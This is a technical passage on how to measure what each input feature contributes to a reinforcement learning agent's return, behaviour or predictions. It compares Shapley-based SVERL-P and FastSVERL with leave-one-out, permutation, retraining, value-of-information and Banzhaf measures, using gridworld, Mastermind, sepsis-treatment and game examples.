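where the weight $w_i$ comes from the Shapley value of feature $i$. A difference in a heavily weighted feature therefore makes two states count as less alike. One version of RSA2C uses marginal removal and the other uses conditional removal. (The paper's abstract has the two labels the wrong way round, but its equations are clear.)

The table shows the average returns (higher is better) of the marginal version, the same design without Shapley weights, and soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard neural-network method.

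| Task | RSA2C | Without Shapley weights | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −140 | −719 | −161 |
| BipedalWalker | 279 | 264 | 314 |
| Ant | 950 to 980 | 950 to 980 | 3,764 |

The learned weights make a very large difference in Pendulum, where the agent must swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. Giving every feature the same weight yields only −693. The benefit is much smaller in BipedalWalker, a two-legged walking task with a few dozen features, and disappears in Ant, which has a four-legged robot and 105 features. Li and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their similarity-based design, which doesn't handle so many features well.

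So prediction attributions can be a useful training signal, at least in small tasks, but they don't show which features the trained agent needs. By the end of training in Pendulum, the marginal version ranks angular speed last of the three features because speed has the least influence on the critic's estimate. The agent might still drop the pendulum if it lost its speed reading, and we could only find this out by measuring outcomes.

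*ReShap* computes Shapley values for the policy's output, so it is a form of behaviour attribution. Its introduction describes SVERL as a way of explaining the outputs of value functions, but SVERL-P was meant to replace that practice as an explanation of performance. The method records the states that a trained agent visits and the actions it takes, then fits a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to imitate the agent. The fitting does not use the Shapley values, so the simpler model's score is not evidence that the attributions are correct.

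In the Atari game MsPacman, decision trees earned almost exactly the same return as two of the original agents. In RoadRunner, also an Atari game, they earned 98.9% and 102.7% as much. A third agent took the same action throughout both games, so any model could copy it. Linear regression, which predicts an action's number and rounds it to the nearest valid one, earned almost nothing in RoadRunner, which has 18 actions. Averaging numbered actions in SHAP causes the same problem.

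In LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, a model that matches an agent's actions more often can still earn a lower return. For one agent, a decision tree chose the same action as the agent in 78% of states but earned only 45.6% of the agent's return. A logistic regression model chose the same action in 73% of states and earned 198.4% of the agent's return.

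## What other ways are there to measure a variable's worth to the agent?

SVERL-P evaluates a policy for each of the $2^n$ coalitions. Removing one feature at a time and measuring the lost return takes less computation. There are several ways to do this, and their results can differ on whether a feature helps the agent at all.

### Leave-one-out

The leave-one-out score of feature $i$ is $v(\mathcal{F}) - v(\mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\})$, the fall in return when the agent loses that feature and keeps the rest. On a 16-square Minesweeper board, scoring every square this way requires 17 returns instead of the 65,536 needed to cover every subset of squares.

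In state 1 of the five-state gridworld, hiding $x$ lowers the return from 6 to 4 and hiding $y$ leaves it at 6, so their scores are 2 and 0, compared with local contributions of 4 and 2. For Agent B at the second junction, direction and distance both score 0, whereas their Shapley shares are 2.5 each.

A user who wants to save money on sensors could easily misread these zeros, because removing any one of the zero-scoring features is safe, but removing several together may not be.

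### Permutation tests

A permutation test scrambles a feature instead of hiding it. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), which applies machine learning to a problem in topology, gives the usual formula for a prediction model $f$ and a dataset $\mathcal{D}$:

$$I_i = S(f, \mathcal{D}) - \mathbb{E}\big[S(f, \mathcal{D}^{(i)})\big].$$

Here $S$ is a score such as accuracy, and $\mathcal{D}^{(i)}$ is the dataset after randomly shuffling the values of feature $i$ among the examples.

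An agent's performance is its return, and a fixed dataset isn't enough to measure how a feature affects it, because bad decisions lead to new states. Instead, one records the feature's values while the agent runs normally, then runs the agent again, replacing the feature's current value at every step with a randomly chosen recorded one. This procedure, which is leave-one-out with marginal removal, scores the feature by the average fall in return over many runs.

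The same paper warns that the test can underestimate the importance of correlated features, because the model gets similar information from the others. Suppose a vehicle turns left whenever it reads a left arrow or a distance of 2 miles. Scrambling one of these values at the second junction leaves the other intact, so the vehicle still turns left and both features score zero.

Scrambling can also make a redundant feature look too important, because a false reading may do more harm than a missing one. Suppose we scramble $y$ in state 1 of the gridworld. The agent sees $x = 1$ with a $y$ value of 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities 3/7, 2/7 and 2/7. It correctly goes East when it sees 1, and it goes North when it sees 3, because it acts as if it were in state 5. The value 2 corresponds to the missing square, where the policy has never had to act. If the agent goes North there too, it needs 7/3 tries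 to leave state 1, so $y$ scores 1.33. If it goes East, it needs 7/5 tries and $y$ scores 0.4. Under conditional removal, $y$ scored 0. Scrambling $x$ gives it a score of 6, three times its leave-one-out score.

### An agent that treats sepsis

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies both kinds of test to an agent that treats simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The simulation, built from about 17,000 intensive-care records, has 716 clinical states, each with 47 features such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and recent doses. The agent chooses among five levels of intravenous fluid and five levels of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and 0 otherwise, so the expected return without discounting is the probability of survival.

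The simulation is small enough for software to calculate the probability of survival exactly for any policy. The trained agent achieves 0.8751, the highest possible. The worst possible policy achieves 0.633, so removing a feature could lower the probability of survival by at most about 0.24.

Gross removed one feature at a time by cutting its connections to the neural network, which is equivalent to always setting the feature to zero. The total fluid dose over the previous four hours mattered far more than any other feature. This dose also ranked first in 93.4% of states in a separate permutation test, but that test measured how often the agent changed its action, so it doesn't show how the dose affects survival.

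Gross suggests that the agent may have learned to continue or adjust the last dose rather than respond to the patient's condition. The tests are good evidence that it relies on the last dose, but weaker evidence that it neglects the patient's condition. Dozens of overlapping features describe that condition, so each could score close to zero even if the agent relied heavily on them as a group. Removing the whole group would test this. The tests also replace a removed value with zero, and depending on how the inputs are scaled, the agent might treat this as the patient having received no fluid.

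### Retraining without the feature

A third approach is to train a new agent without the feature and compare its return with the original's. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026), which covers gamma-ray telescopes, recommends the equivalent for prediction models. Because the new model is trained without the feature, it never receives the unrealistic inputs that scrambling creates. This approach requires one training run per feature, which is manageable for the ten or so features typical of that field.

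A retrained agent reveals little about the existing one, and a feature that helps one can even hurt the other. Suppose a light shows which of two doors hides a prize of 10, and each door is equally likely to hide it. A badly trained agent always opens the other door, so it earns nothing. If we hide the light using conditional removal, the agent opens each door half the time and earns 5 on average. Leave-one-out and SVERL-P therefore both give the light a value of −5. A competent new agent would earn 10 with the light and 5 without it, so retraining gives the light a value of +5. The +5 is useful for deciding whether to install a light, but debugging the existing agent requires the −5.

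Retraining also shares leave-one-out's problem with redundancy, because an agent that trains without the distance learns to use the arrow. *Quantifying First-Order Markov Violations in Noisy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that dropping any single state variable lowered performance in each of three standard control tasks, but that Acrobot, in which a two-part arm swings itself upright, had more redundancy than CartPole or Pendulum.

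The new agent's performance also depends on whether training finds a good policy. Terpin and D'Andrea (2025), in *Privileged observations enable rapid and reliable policy discovery*, trained agents to control a cylinder in a small water channel by rotating it. Some agents had to increase the drag on the cylinder and others to reduce it. All of them could observe the drag and the cylinder's rotation, but only some received a detailed map of the water's flow. Each version had ten one-hour training runs.

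| | Increase in drag | Reduction in drag |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the flow map | 25.5% | 32.4% |
| Trained without the flow map | 1.8% | 31.4% |
| Recorded actions replayed without any observations | 23.2% | 32.1% |
| Simple back-and-forth rotation without any observations | 26.6% | 29.7% |

By the retraining measure, the flow map is worth 23.7 percentage points when the goal is to increase drag and only 1 point when the goal is to reduce it. Yet a simple back-and-forth rotation that uses no observations increases drag by 26.6%, so the agents needed the flow map to discover a good policy but not to carry one out.

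Terpin and D'Andrea link the difference between the two tasks to a brief initial fall in drag, which occurred in 94.4% of the trajectories they analysed. The fall rewards an agent trying to reduce drag and discourages one trying to increase it, even when the same actions would increase drag later.

The replays don't show that the trained agent could do without its flow map either. They bypass the policy, which might respond badly to a blank map. To measure how much the agent relies on the map, one would have to hide it while the policy chooses actions.

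### The value of information

Decision theory has a measure that doesn't depend on how well training goes. The value of information, which Howard defined in 1966, is the difference between the best expected result with an observation and the best expected result without it. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use the same comparison to define when an observation is material. Write $J(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ from the task's usual starting states, and $\Pi_C$ for the set of policies that depend only on the features in $C$. The value of feature $i$ to an agent that already sees $C$ is then

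$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_{C \cup \{i\}}} J(\pi) \;-\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J(\pi).$$

Adding feature $i$ to the set $C$ can't lower the best achievable return, because the agent can ignore the extra feature, so every policy in $\Pi_C$ is also in $\Pi_{C \cup \{i\}}$. Shapley values calculated from these re-optimised returns can't be negative either, because they are averages of the changes in return from adding a feature.

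SVERL-P shares can be negative because $\pi_C$ imitates the original agent instead of making the best use of the available features. For an optimal agent, the leave-one-out score can't be negative, since no policy with partial information can achieve a higher expected return than the original. A negative share, such as $y$'s in state 2 of the gridworld, must therefore come from coalitions that are also missing another feature.

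We can calculate what re-optimising would change in the gridworld. The table shows the average return per episode when features are hidden everywhere and the agent has no memory.

| | Neither visible | $x$ only | $y$ only | Both visible | Share of $x$ | Share of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional removal | 3 | 6.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Re-optimised agent | 4.05 | 6.5 | 5.09 | 6.5 | 1.93 | 0.52 |

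With neither coordinate visible, the re-optimised agent earns the same 4.05 as the agent with revised weights in the global calculation. An extra feature can still hurt the re-optimised agent in particular states. It takes an average of 1.71 tries to leave state 2 if it sees only $y$, compared with 1.41 if it sees nothing. But seeing $y$ saves it more than this in the other states, so it benefits on average.

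The value of information has no useful equivalent of the local contribution. If we optimise an agent for one known state, it can take the best action there without observing anything, so every feature is worth zero. A feature is valuable to an optimal agent only because it distinguishes between states that have different best actions.

Everitt and colleagues also show how to identify some worthless observations without calculating any returns. Their method uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which variables affect which others, what the agent observes, and what determines its reward. An observation is worthless if, given the agent's decision and its other observations, it carries no further information about the rewards that the decision can affect. In the diagram, this means that the decision and the other observations d-separate it from those rewards, blocking every path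 along which information could flow.

One example is a university that predicts applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In the diagram, the school affects the quality of a student's education, which affects the grade, but gender affects neither. The predictor therefore has an incentive to use the school but not gender. An earlier paper, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), calls this kind of incentive an observation incentive.

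Everitt and colleagues proved that no test based on the diagram alone could rule out more observations. An observation that the diagram doesn't rule out has value under at least one set of probabilities and rewards, but it may have none in the case at hand. At the road junctions, the vehicle's location determines the arrow, the distance and the correct turn. The diagram can't rule out the arrow or the distance, yet each has no value to a driver who can see the other.

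The proof also covers only problems with a single decision. Everitt and colleagues mention that fixing the policies for later decisions can turn a series of decisions into a single one. Local SVERL-P similarly fixes the agent's behaviour outside the state being explained, but it also fixes how the agent responds to missing information.

### Blinding an agent to an object

Some inputs are hard to interpret one at a time. An agent that plays a video game from the screen has thousands of pixels as features, and few people would want to know what a single pixel contributes. *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020) studies what happens when a whole object is hidden from the agent in CoinRun, a game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the share of levels the agent fails is a good measure of lost performance.

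Hilton and colleagues identified the parts of the agent's neural network that seemed to detect particular objects. They then edited the network's weights by hand to make one version of the agent blind to buzzsaws and another blind to enemies moving left, and tested each version on 10,000 levels.

| Levels failed because of: | Buzzsaws | Enemies moving left | Enemies moving right | Other or several causes |
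|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The edits mostly affected the intended object, though blinding the agent to enemies moving left also increased failures from enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The experiment is stronger evidence than a picture of what the network appears to respond to, because it confirms a specific prediction about how the agent will fail.

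The last row shows that the buzzsaw edit was incomplete. Making the buzzsaws invisible raised the failure rate by about 32 percentage points, while the edit raised it by only 12. Hilton and colleagues infer that the network has other ways to detect buzzsaws. The network can therefore contain redundancy, as its inputs can, and the effect of removing one internal detector then underestimates the object's importance.

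Making a buzzsaw invisible is also different from leaving the agent unsure whether one is there. When the buzzsaw is invisible, the agent sees a clear path and runs into the blade. Under conditional removal, it would act as though a buzzsaw might be there, in proportion to how often it had met one in similar scenes, and would presumably jump more often.

### Banzhaf values

Leave-one-out uses only one coalition, so one can fix its problem with redundancy by averaging over more of them. Shapley values do this, but so do Banzhaf values, which Beechey and colleagues mention as an alternative way to assign credit. The Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally:

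$$\beta_i(v) = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{C \subseteq \mathcal{F} \setminus \{i\}} \big[\,v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\,\big].$$

The Shapley and Banzhaf values are the same for two features, so all the two-feature examples would give the same results with either, but they can differ for three or more. In the parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 seats, each party turns a losing coalition into a winning one in two of the four possible combinations of the other parties. Each Banzhaf value is therefore 1/2, and the three add up to 1.5, although passing a bill is worth only 1. Banzhaf values violate the efficiency axiom, so they can't be read as shares of the return.

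The difference between these measures is easiest to see if we imagine that each of the other features is available with probability $q$, independently of the rest. Feature $i$'s expected marginal contribution is then its leave-one-out score if $q = 1$, and its Banzhaf value if $q = 1/2$. If we first draw $q$ at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely, the result is the Shapley value. This follows from

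$$\int_0^1 q^{|C|}(1-q)^{n-1-|C|}\,dq = \frac{|C|!\,(n-1-|C|)!}{n!}.$$

When there are many features, Banzhaf values give almost all the weight to coalitions with about half of them. For a given square on a 16-square Minesweeper board, the coalition of all 15 other squares has a weight of 1/16 in the Shapley value but 1/32,768 in the Banzhaf value.

Banzhaf values are a poor choice when many features duplicate one another. Suppose an agent has ten identical sensors, any one of which raises its return by 5. The Shapley value gives each sensor 0.5. The Banzhaf value gives each about 0.01, because a sensor adds something only when the other nine are all missing, which is the case in one of 512 coalitions. If $q$ is the probability that each other sensor is present, the Banzhaf value sets $q = 1/2$ and the Shapley value draws $q$ uniformly at random. Neither is realistic for a machine whose sensors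 rarely fail, and a $q$ close to 1 would describe the risk better.

### Behaviour other than return

Return isn't always the quantity that the user cares about. *BXRL*, published in March 2026, defines a behaviour measure as any function $m$ that assigns a number to a policy. For example, one can measure how much a self-driving car tailgates by its average probability of not slowing down when it is close to the car in front:

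$$m(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}}\big[1 - \pi(\text{slow down} \mid o)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}$ is a fixed collection of such situations. The proposal is to replace the expected return in SVERL-P with $m$, so that a coalition's value is $m(\pi_C)$. An invented example in the paper has the distance to the car ahead contributing +0.23 to a behaviour and relative speed contributing −0.11. Its contribution is the definition, since it doesn't implement the method.

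Expected return is one possible $m$, but the paper's own examples depend only on the agent's action probabilities. They are easier to calculate because there is no need to run the agent, but they measure behaviour instead of outcomes. For example, a feature could contribute a great deal to tailgating without affecting the number of collisions.

The user also has to choose carefully which situations to average over. The tailgating measure is an average of action probabilities, so by linearity a feature's share is the average of its behaviour attributions over $\mathcal{D}_{\text{close}}$. If the user instead averaged the probability of slowing down over all the states the car normally visits, conditional removal would give every feature zero, because behaviour attributions cancel out across the occupancy distribution. Restricting the measure to close encounters avoids this.

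The driving agent in *BXRL* shows why one might want such a measure. During training it first learned to survive by slowing down and keeping to the right, then learned to drive faster, which caused more collisions but earned enough extra reward to make up for them. An attribution of return would count the features that help the car speed up as beneficial. To study the collisions, *BXRL* defines a measure from six hand-picked situations in which the agent's action led to a crash two steps later. Six situations are enough to illustrate the idea, but a user would need many more to be confident that the measure captured dangerous driving in general.

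The table compares the measures for an agent with $n$ features. The costs are for exact calculation, without the shortcuts that sampling allows.

| Measure | Question it answers | Retrains? | Redundant features | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | How much return does this agent lose without the feature? | No | Zero if the others suffice | $n + 1$ returns |
| Permutation test | How much does it lose if the feature's readings are random? | No | Often too low, sometimes too high | $n + 1$ returns, over many shuffles |
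| Retraining | How much worse is an agent that learns without the feature? | Yes | Near zero if the others suffice | $n + 1$ training runs, preferably repeated |
| Value of information | How much worse is the best possible policy without it? | Re-optimises | Zero if the others suffice | $n + 1$ optimal policies |
| Model editing | How much does the agent lose without one internal detector? | No | Too low if other detectors remain | Analysis by hand, then one return per edit |
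| Banzhaf value | What does the feature add to a random coalition? | No | Credit shrinks quickly as duplicates multiply | $2^n$ returns |
| SVERL-P | What is the feature's share of the return? | No | Duplicates split the credit | $2^n$ returns |
| *BXRL* version of SVERL-P | What is its share of a chosen behaviour? | No | Duplicates split the credit | $2^n$ values of $m$ |

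## Can the contributions be computed in large problems?

An exact Shapley value requires a return for every coalition, and each added feature doubles the number of coalitions. According to Beechey and Şimşek, explaining one state takes computation on the order of $2^n \times |\mathcal{S}|$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states, because conditional removal averages over the matching states for each of the $2^n$ coalitions. Attributing return takes more computation because each coalition gives the agent a different policy, whose return must be calculated or simulated separately. Explaining every state takes $2^n \times |\mathcal{S}|$ of these calculations or simulations.

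Beechey and colleagues have summed over every coalition in problems as large as a 16-square Minesweeper board, which has 65,536 coalitions and about 175,000 states. They explained two successive boards. In the 2025 framework, they estimated the returns by simulating games, so only the sum over coalitions was exact. A problem with 36 features would have about 69 billion coalitions.

In games without repeated positions, the action-value shortcut reduces the number of returns to estimate but not the number of coalitions, so large problems still require approximation.

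### Estimating a contribution by simulation

Sampling avoids the sum over all coalitions. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues outlined a procedure for estimating the local contribution of feature $i$ in state $s$, which amounts to the following steps:

1. Put the features in a random order, and let $C$ be the features that come before $i$.
2. Start a run in $s$ with $C$ and $i$ visible. Whenever the agent is in $s$, draw a state $s'$ from $p^\pi(\cdot \mid s_{C \cup \{i\}})$ and act as the agent would in $s'$. Follow $\pi$ everywhere else, and record the return.
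3. Do the same with only $C$ visible, drawing from $p^\pi(\cdot \mid s_C)$.
4. Subtract the return in step 3 from the return in step 2.

The average difference over many repetitions approaches the Shapley value, because a random order produces each coalition with probability equal to its weight in the Shapley formula.

For the $x$ coordinate in state 1 of the five-state gridworld, one repetition might use the order that puts $y$ first. With both coordinates visible, only state 1 matches, so the agent goes East and earns 6. With only $y$ visible, the agent might draw state 2, go North and bump into the missing square, then draw state 1 and go East. Its return is then 5, so the difference for this repetition is 1. The differences average 2 when $y$ comes first and 6 when $x$ comes first, which gives the correct contribution of 4.

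The differences vary a lot because an agent that sees neither coordinate sometimes takes dozens of tries to leave the square. Their variance is 28, so a standard error of 0.1 requires about 2,800 repetitions, each with two runs. That is a lot for a grid with two features, but the number of repetitions depends on the variance and not directly on the number of coalitions, so sampling can work with many features.

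An estimator can also reveal all the features one by one in the same order, which gives a difference for every feature from only $n + 1$ coalitions. *IMPACT-VLA* (2026), which studies robot policies that respond to images and language, tests this kind of estimator in a simulated game small enough for exact calculation. The players are blocks, each covering one type of input during one phase of the task. With 128 random orders, the mean absolute error was below 0.03 and the rank correlation with the exact values was above 0.89 in all three versions of the game. For $N$ blocks, 128 orders take $128(N + 1)$ evaluations, which is fewer than full enumeration takes only if there are at least 11 blocks.

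Choosing coalitions more carefully can reduce the number of evaluations. *ShapleyOG* (2026) uses the results so far to decide which coalition to evaluate next. On average, it had a lower error than the best non-adaptive estimators in the same total time, even when an evaluation took only a tenth of a second. SVERL-P looks like a good candidate for such a method because one evaluation may require hundreds of simulated runs, but the paper doesn't test this combination. Beechey and colleagues did not test their own sampling procedures.

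### Finding matching states

Sampling still needs states drawn from $p^\pi(\cdot \mid s_C)$, which is a different distribution for every combination of visible values. Beechey and colleagues call learning these distributions "not trivial".

The simplest approach is to record the states that the agent visits and choose at random from those that match the features it sees. This works well if the agent sees only one or two features, because many recorded states will match. If it sees most of them, the only match may be the current state. The estimated policy is then identical to the original, and the hidden features seem to contribute nothing. Recording more states helps, but the number of possible combinations of feature values grows much faster than the number of states that can be recorded.

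One could instead train a model to generate plausible values for the hidden features, as Frye and colleagues did in supervised learning. Beechey and colleagues suggest adapting this method and argue that the model doesn't need to be exact, because good policies usually visit few of the states in a large problem.

Li and colleagues use kernel methods, which measure how similar states are, instead of generating states. They represent each conditional distribution by a weighted average of recorded states, giving more weight to those that resemble the current state in the visible features. A coalition's value is then an inner product, which takes little computation. But the calculation depends on the form of their critic and covers only prediction attribution.

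### How FastSVERL works

Contributions sampled for one state don't help explain another, and they become out of date when the policy changes. Beechey and Şimşek therefore developed FastSVERL (NeurIPS 2025), which trains neural networks to estimate contributions for any state the agent visits. Return attribution requires three networks, which can be called the imitation network, the value network and the attribution network.

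The imitation network estimates $\pi_C$. Its input is a state in which a special value replaces the hidden features, and it tries to predict what the agent does when it sees everything. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi,\, a,\, C}\Big[\big(\pi(a \mid s) - \hat\pi(a \mid s, C; \beta)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $\beta$ stands for the network's parameters and training draws actions uniformly. Since $\pi_C$ is the closest policy to the original on partial information, it is also the output that minimises this loss. The loss can't fall to zero, because the network doesn't have enough information to predict every action. Any special value outside the normal range would do in theory, but Beechey and Şimşek found that very large values made training unstable.

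The value network estimates the expected return $v_{s_e}(C)$, where $s_e$ is the state to explain. Instead of training a separate network for every state and coalition, FastSVERL supplies $s_e$ and $C$ as extra inputs to a single network. The agent follows the imitation network in $s_e$ and its original policy everywhere else. The on-policy version collects new experience from this mixed policy and minimises

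$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma V^-(s' \mid s_e, C) - V(s \mid s_e, C; \beta)\big)^2\Big].$$

This makes the estimate for a state match the next reward $r$ plus the discounted estimate for the next state $s'$. The estimate $V^-$ comes from an older copy of the network, which keeps the target steady.

At every step of data collection, the on-policy version draws $s_e$ and $C$ independently of the agent's current state. The agent therefore acts on partial information only if it is in $s_e$. In a problem with a million equally common states, this would happen about once in a million steps, so the network would be trained on very few examples of what hiding features does.

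The off-policy version reuses old experience and estimates the value of each action, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(\beta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(r + \gamma Q^-(s', a' \mid s_e, C) - Q(s, a \mid s_e, C; \beta)\big)^2\Big],$$

where $a'$ is an action that the mixed policy would take in $s'$. The expected return is then

$$v_{s_e}(C) \approx \sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s_e, C)\, Q(s_e, a \mid s_e, C).$$

This formula applies the partial-information policy directly in $s_e$, so the network needn't learn the effect of the first decision from rare coincidences.

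The attribution network takes a state and outputs one number $\hat\phi_i$ per feature. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim p^\pi,\, C}\Big[\Big(v_s(C) - v_s(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C} \hat\phi_i(s; \theta)\Big)^2\Big],$$

so it looks for numbers whose sum over each coalition is close to what the coalition adds to the return. Training draws coalitions, excluding the empty and full ones, with probability proportional to

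$$\frac{1}{\binom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n - |C|)}.$$

This favours very small and very large coalitions. With 16 features, for instance, a coalition of one feature comes up about four times as often as a coalition of eight. The network's numbers needn't add up to the total gain, so a final correction spreads the discrepancy equally:

$$\phi_i = \hat\phi_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big(V^\pi(s) - v_s(\emptyset) - \sum_j \hat\phi_j\Big).$$

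State 1 of the gridworld shows why the correction matters. The return is 0 with neither coordinate visible, 6 with only $x$, 4 with only $y$ and 6 with both. The best fit to the one-coordinate coalitions is 6 for $x$ and 4 for $y$, which add up to 10 instead of the true total of 6. The correction subtracts 2 from each, which gives the Shapley values of 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$.

Beechey and Şimşek prove that perfectly trained imitation and attribution networks give exact answers in states the agent visits, if the networks are flexible enough and the attribution network receives exact coalition values. They have no such proof for the value network, because no one has established whether this kind of deep reinforcement learning converges in general.

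FastSVERL estimates only local contributions. A global version could use a simpler value network without $s_e$ as an input, because the agent would follow $\pi_C$ everywhere. But it would need reliable estimates of $\pi_C$ in states that the original agent never visits, where the imitation network has no training data.

### Accuracy in small problems

The experiments cover return less fully than behaviour and prediction.

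| Experiment | Behaviour and prediction | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Mastermind with 8 features, gridworld | Compared with exact values | Compared with exact values |
| Mastermind with 15 features | Compared with exact values | No exact values |
| Hypercube | Training needed to reach a set error | Not included |
| Mastermind with 24 to 36 features | Convergence of both networks | Convergence of the attribution network |
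| Reweighted old data | Compared with exact values | Not included |
| Training alongside the agent | Compared with exact values | Compared with exact values |
| Single-sample training | Large savings | Little saving |

The main accuracy test uses Mastermind-222, in which the agent has two guesses to find a two-letter code made of As and Bs. The digits give the code length, the number of guesses and the number of possible letters. The game has only 8 features and 53 states, which is small enough for Beechey and Şimşek to calculate exact values. The agent was a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate the value of each action.

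Over 20 runs, the mean squared errors of all three networks fell below 0.01. Errors in one network made the next less accurate. The value network was less accurate when it used the imitation network instead of the exact $\pi_C$, and the attribution network was less accurate when trained on estimated returns. The value network converged faster with off-policy training than with on-policy training.

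A squared error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. This is small compared with the returns, which range from −2 to 1. But the gain in return is divided among eight features, so an error of that size could change the ranking of features with small contributions.

Results were similar in the five-state gridworld. They were also similar for behaviour and prediction in Mastermind-333, which has 15 features and over 100,000 states. Beechey and Şimşek considered exact return contributions infeasible to compute in Mastermind-333. But no board can recur during a game, so each return contribution is a weighted sum of the behaviour contributions for the 27 possible guesses. They already had the exact behaviour contributions, so they could have used them to test the return estimates at this size too.

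The Hypercube experiments measured how the training needed grows with the size of the problem. The agent moves through a grid with $n$ dimensions and $l$ positions along each, which gives $n$ features and $l^n$ states. The number of updates needed to reach an error of 0.01 grew roughly as a power of the number of states. For a given number of states, adding features made little difference, so FastSVERL seems to avoid the exponential growth in computation with the number of features, at least for behaviour and prediction.

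### Mastermind with up to 36 features

The largest experiments use four-letter codes from a three-letter alphabet, with four, five or six guesses. The main results cover behaviour, and the appendix adds results for prediction and return. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| | 4 guesses | 5 guesses | 6 guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 24 | 30 | 36 |
| States (at least) | 4.3 × 10⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁹ | 2.8 × 10¹¹ |
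| Behaviour: updates for imitation network | 1.10 million | 1.29 million | 1.18 million |
| Behaviour: updates for attribution network | 0.73 million | 0.78 million | 0.71 million |
| Behaviour: final attribution loss | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 0.0019 |
| Prediction: updates for attribution network | 0.60 million | 0.59 million | 0.92 million |
| Prediction: final attribution loss | 0.157 | 0.177 | 0.170 |
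| Return: updates for attribution network | 0.68 million | 0.57 million | 0.56 million |
| Return: final attribution loss | 0.158 | 0.633 | 0.757 |

The amount of training hardly changes even when the number of states grows more than 6,000-fold. Beechey and Şimşek ran all of this on one workstation with a single consumer graphics card but did not record how long it took.

The task may be easier than you would expect from the number of states. A trained DQN agent normally picks the guess with the highest estimated value, so it always makes the same guess on the same board. There are only 81 possible codes, so the agent can play at most 81 different games. Every game starts with the same empty board and, with six guesses, adds at most five more. The agent therefore meets at most 406 boards with six guesses, and at most 244 with four. This could explain why the amount of training stays flat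 here but grows with the number of states in Hypercube.

These runs also do not show that the contributions are correct, because Beechey and Şimşek report only whether training stabilises. They treat exact values as infeasible to compute at this size, but checking a few boards may be feasible. If the agent meets only 406 boards, computing exact behaviour contributions for one board would take about $3 \times 10^{13}$ comparisons (406 boards for each of $2^{36}$ coalitions), which a modern graphics card could manage.

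The attribution losses can't replace such a check. Beechey and Şimşek take a loss near zero as a sign that the network has learned to explain the estimates it receives. With three or more features, though, even exact contributions usually leave some loss, because one number per feature can't match the value of every coalition. For example, if any one of three features raises the return by 5 and the others then add nothing, the lowest possible loss is 2.5, even though the corrected contributions of 5/3 each are exact.

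The return results are the hardest to interpret. The loss rises from 0.158 to 0.757, and the wider range of returns in the longer games explains only part of that increase. The value network's loss does not settle, so Beechey and Şimşek stopped its training after as many updates as the agent itself had needed. The attribution network then converged, but possibly on contributions to badly estimated returns.

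Beechey and Şimşek also present a behaviour explanation for one board with 36 features. The agent has made four guesses and is about to guess CCCB, the correct code. The explanation gives most of the credit to guesses 2 to 4 and almost none to guess 1. Beechey and Şimşek call guess 1 redundant because the later guesses show that the code has one B and three Cs.

Guess 1 received little credit, but the code can't be deduced without it. Guesses 2 to 4 leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. Guess 1 was AACA, and its clue was one letter in the right place and none misplaced, which rules out CCBC. The low credit might still be right, because the agent's later guesses depend on that clue and so may carry the same information. It might also be an approximation error. The explanation looked sensible either way, so looking sensible is weak evidence that an explanation is accurate.

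The row for guess 6 gives a more reliable check. It is empty whenever the agent still has a decision to make, so its exact contribution is zero, and the network's estimate is close to zero.

### Old data, changing agents and cheaper training

FastSVERL normally learns from states that the current agent visits. If the agent can't be run again, the only data available may be from its training, and earlier versions of the policy will have produced most of it. Beechey and Şimşek weight each recorded step by $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)/\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)$, the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy at the time. In Mastermind-222, these weights made the imitation network more accurate, though not as accurate as it was with fresh data. In the gridworld, they helped only when the weights in each batch were divided by their sum; otherwise, errors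 were larger than with no weighting. Limiting extreme weights also reduced accuracy.

It isn't clear why the weights help. They are meant to correct how often each state appears, but the average weight in any state is

$$\sum_a \pi_t(a \mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_t(a \mid s)} = 1,$$

provided the old policy sometimes takes every action that the current one takes. Since the training loss depends on the state and not on the recorded action, the weights on average leave the state frequencies unchanged. The improvement may come from a side effect of using limited data in normalised batches, which could favour steps where the old and new policies agree.

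A user may also want explanations while the agent is still learning. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside the agent, with 1, 2, 10 or 50 updates for each policy update. The errors in prediction contributions rose sharply with 1 or 2 updates when the agent's performance suddenly improved, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50. The pattern was similar for the other kinds of attribution, except that the number of updates made little difference to behaviour contributions in the gridworld.

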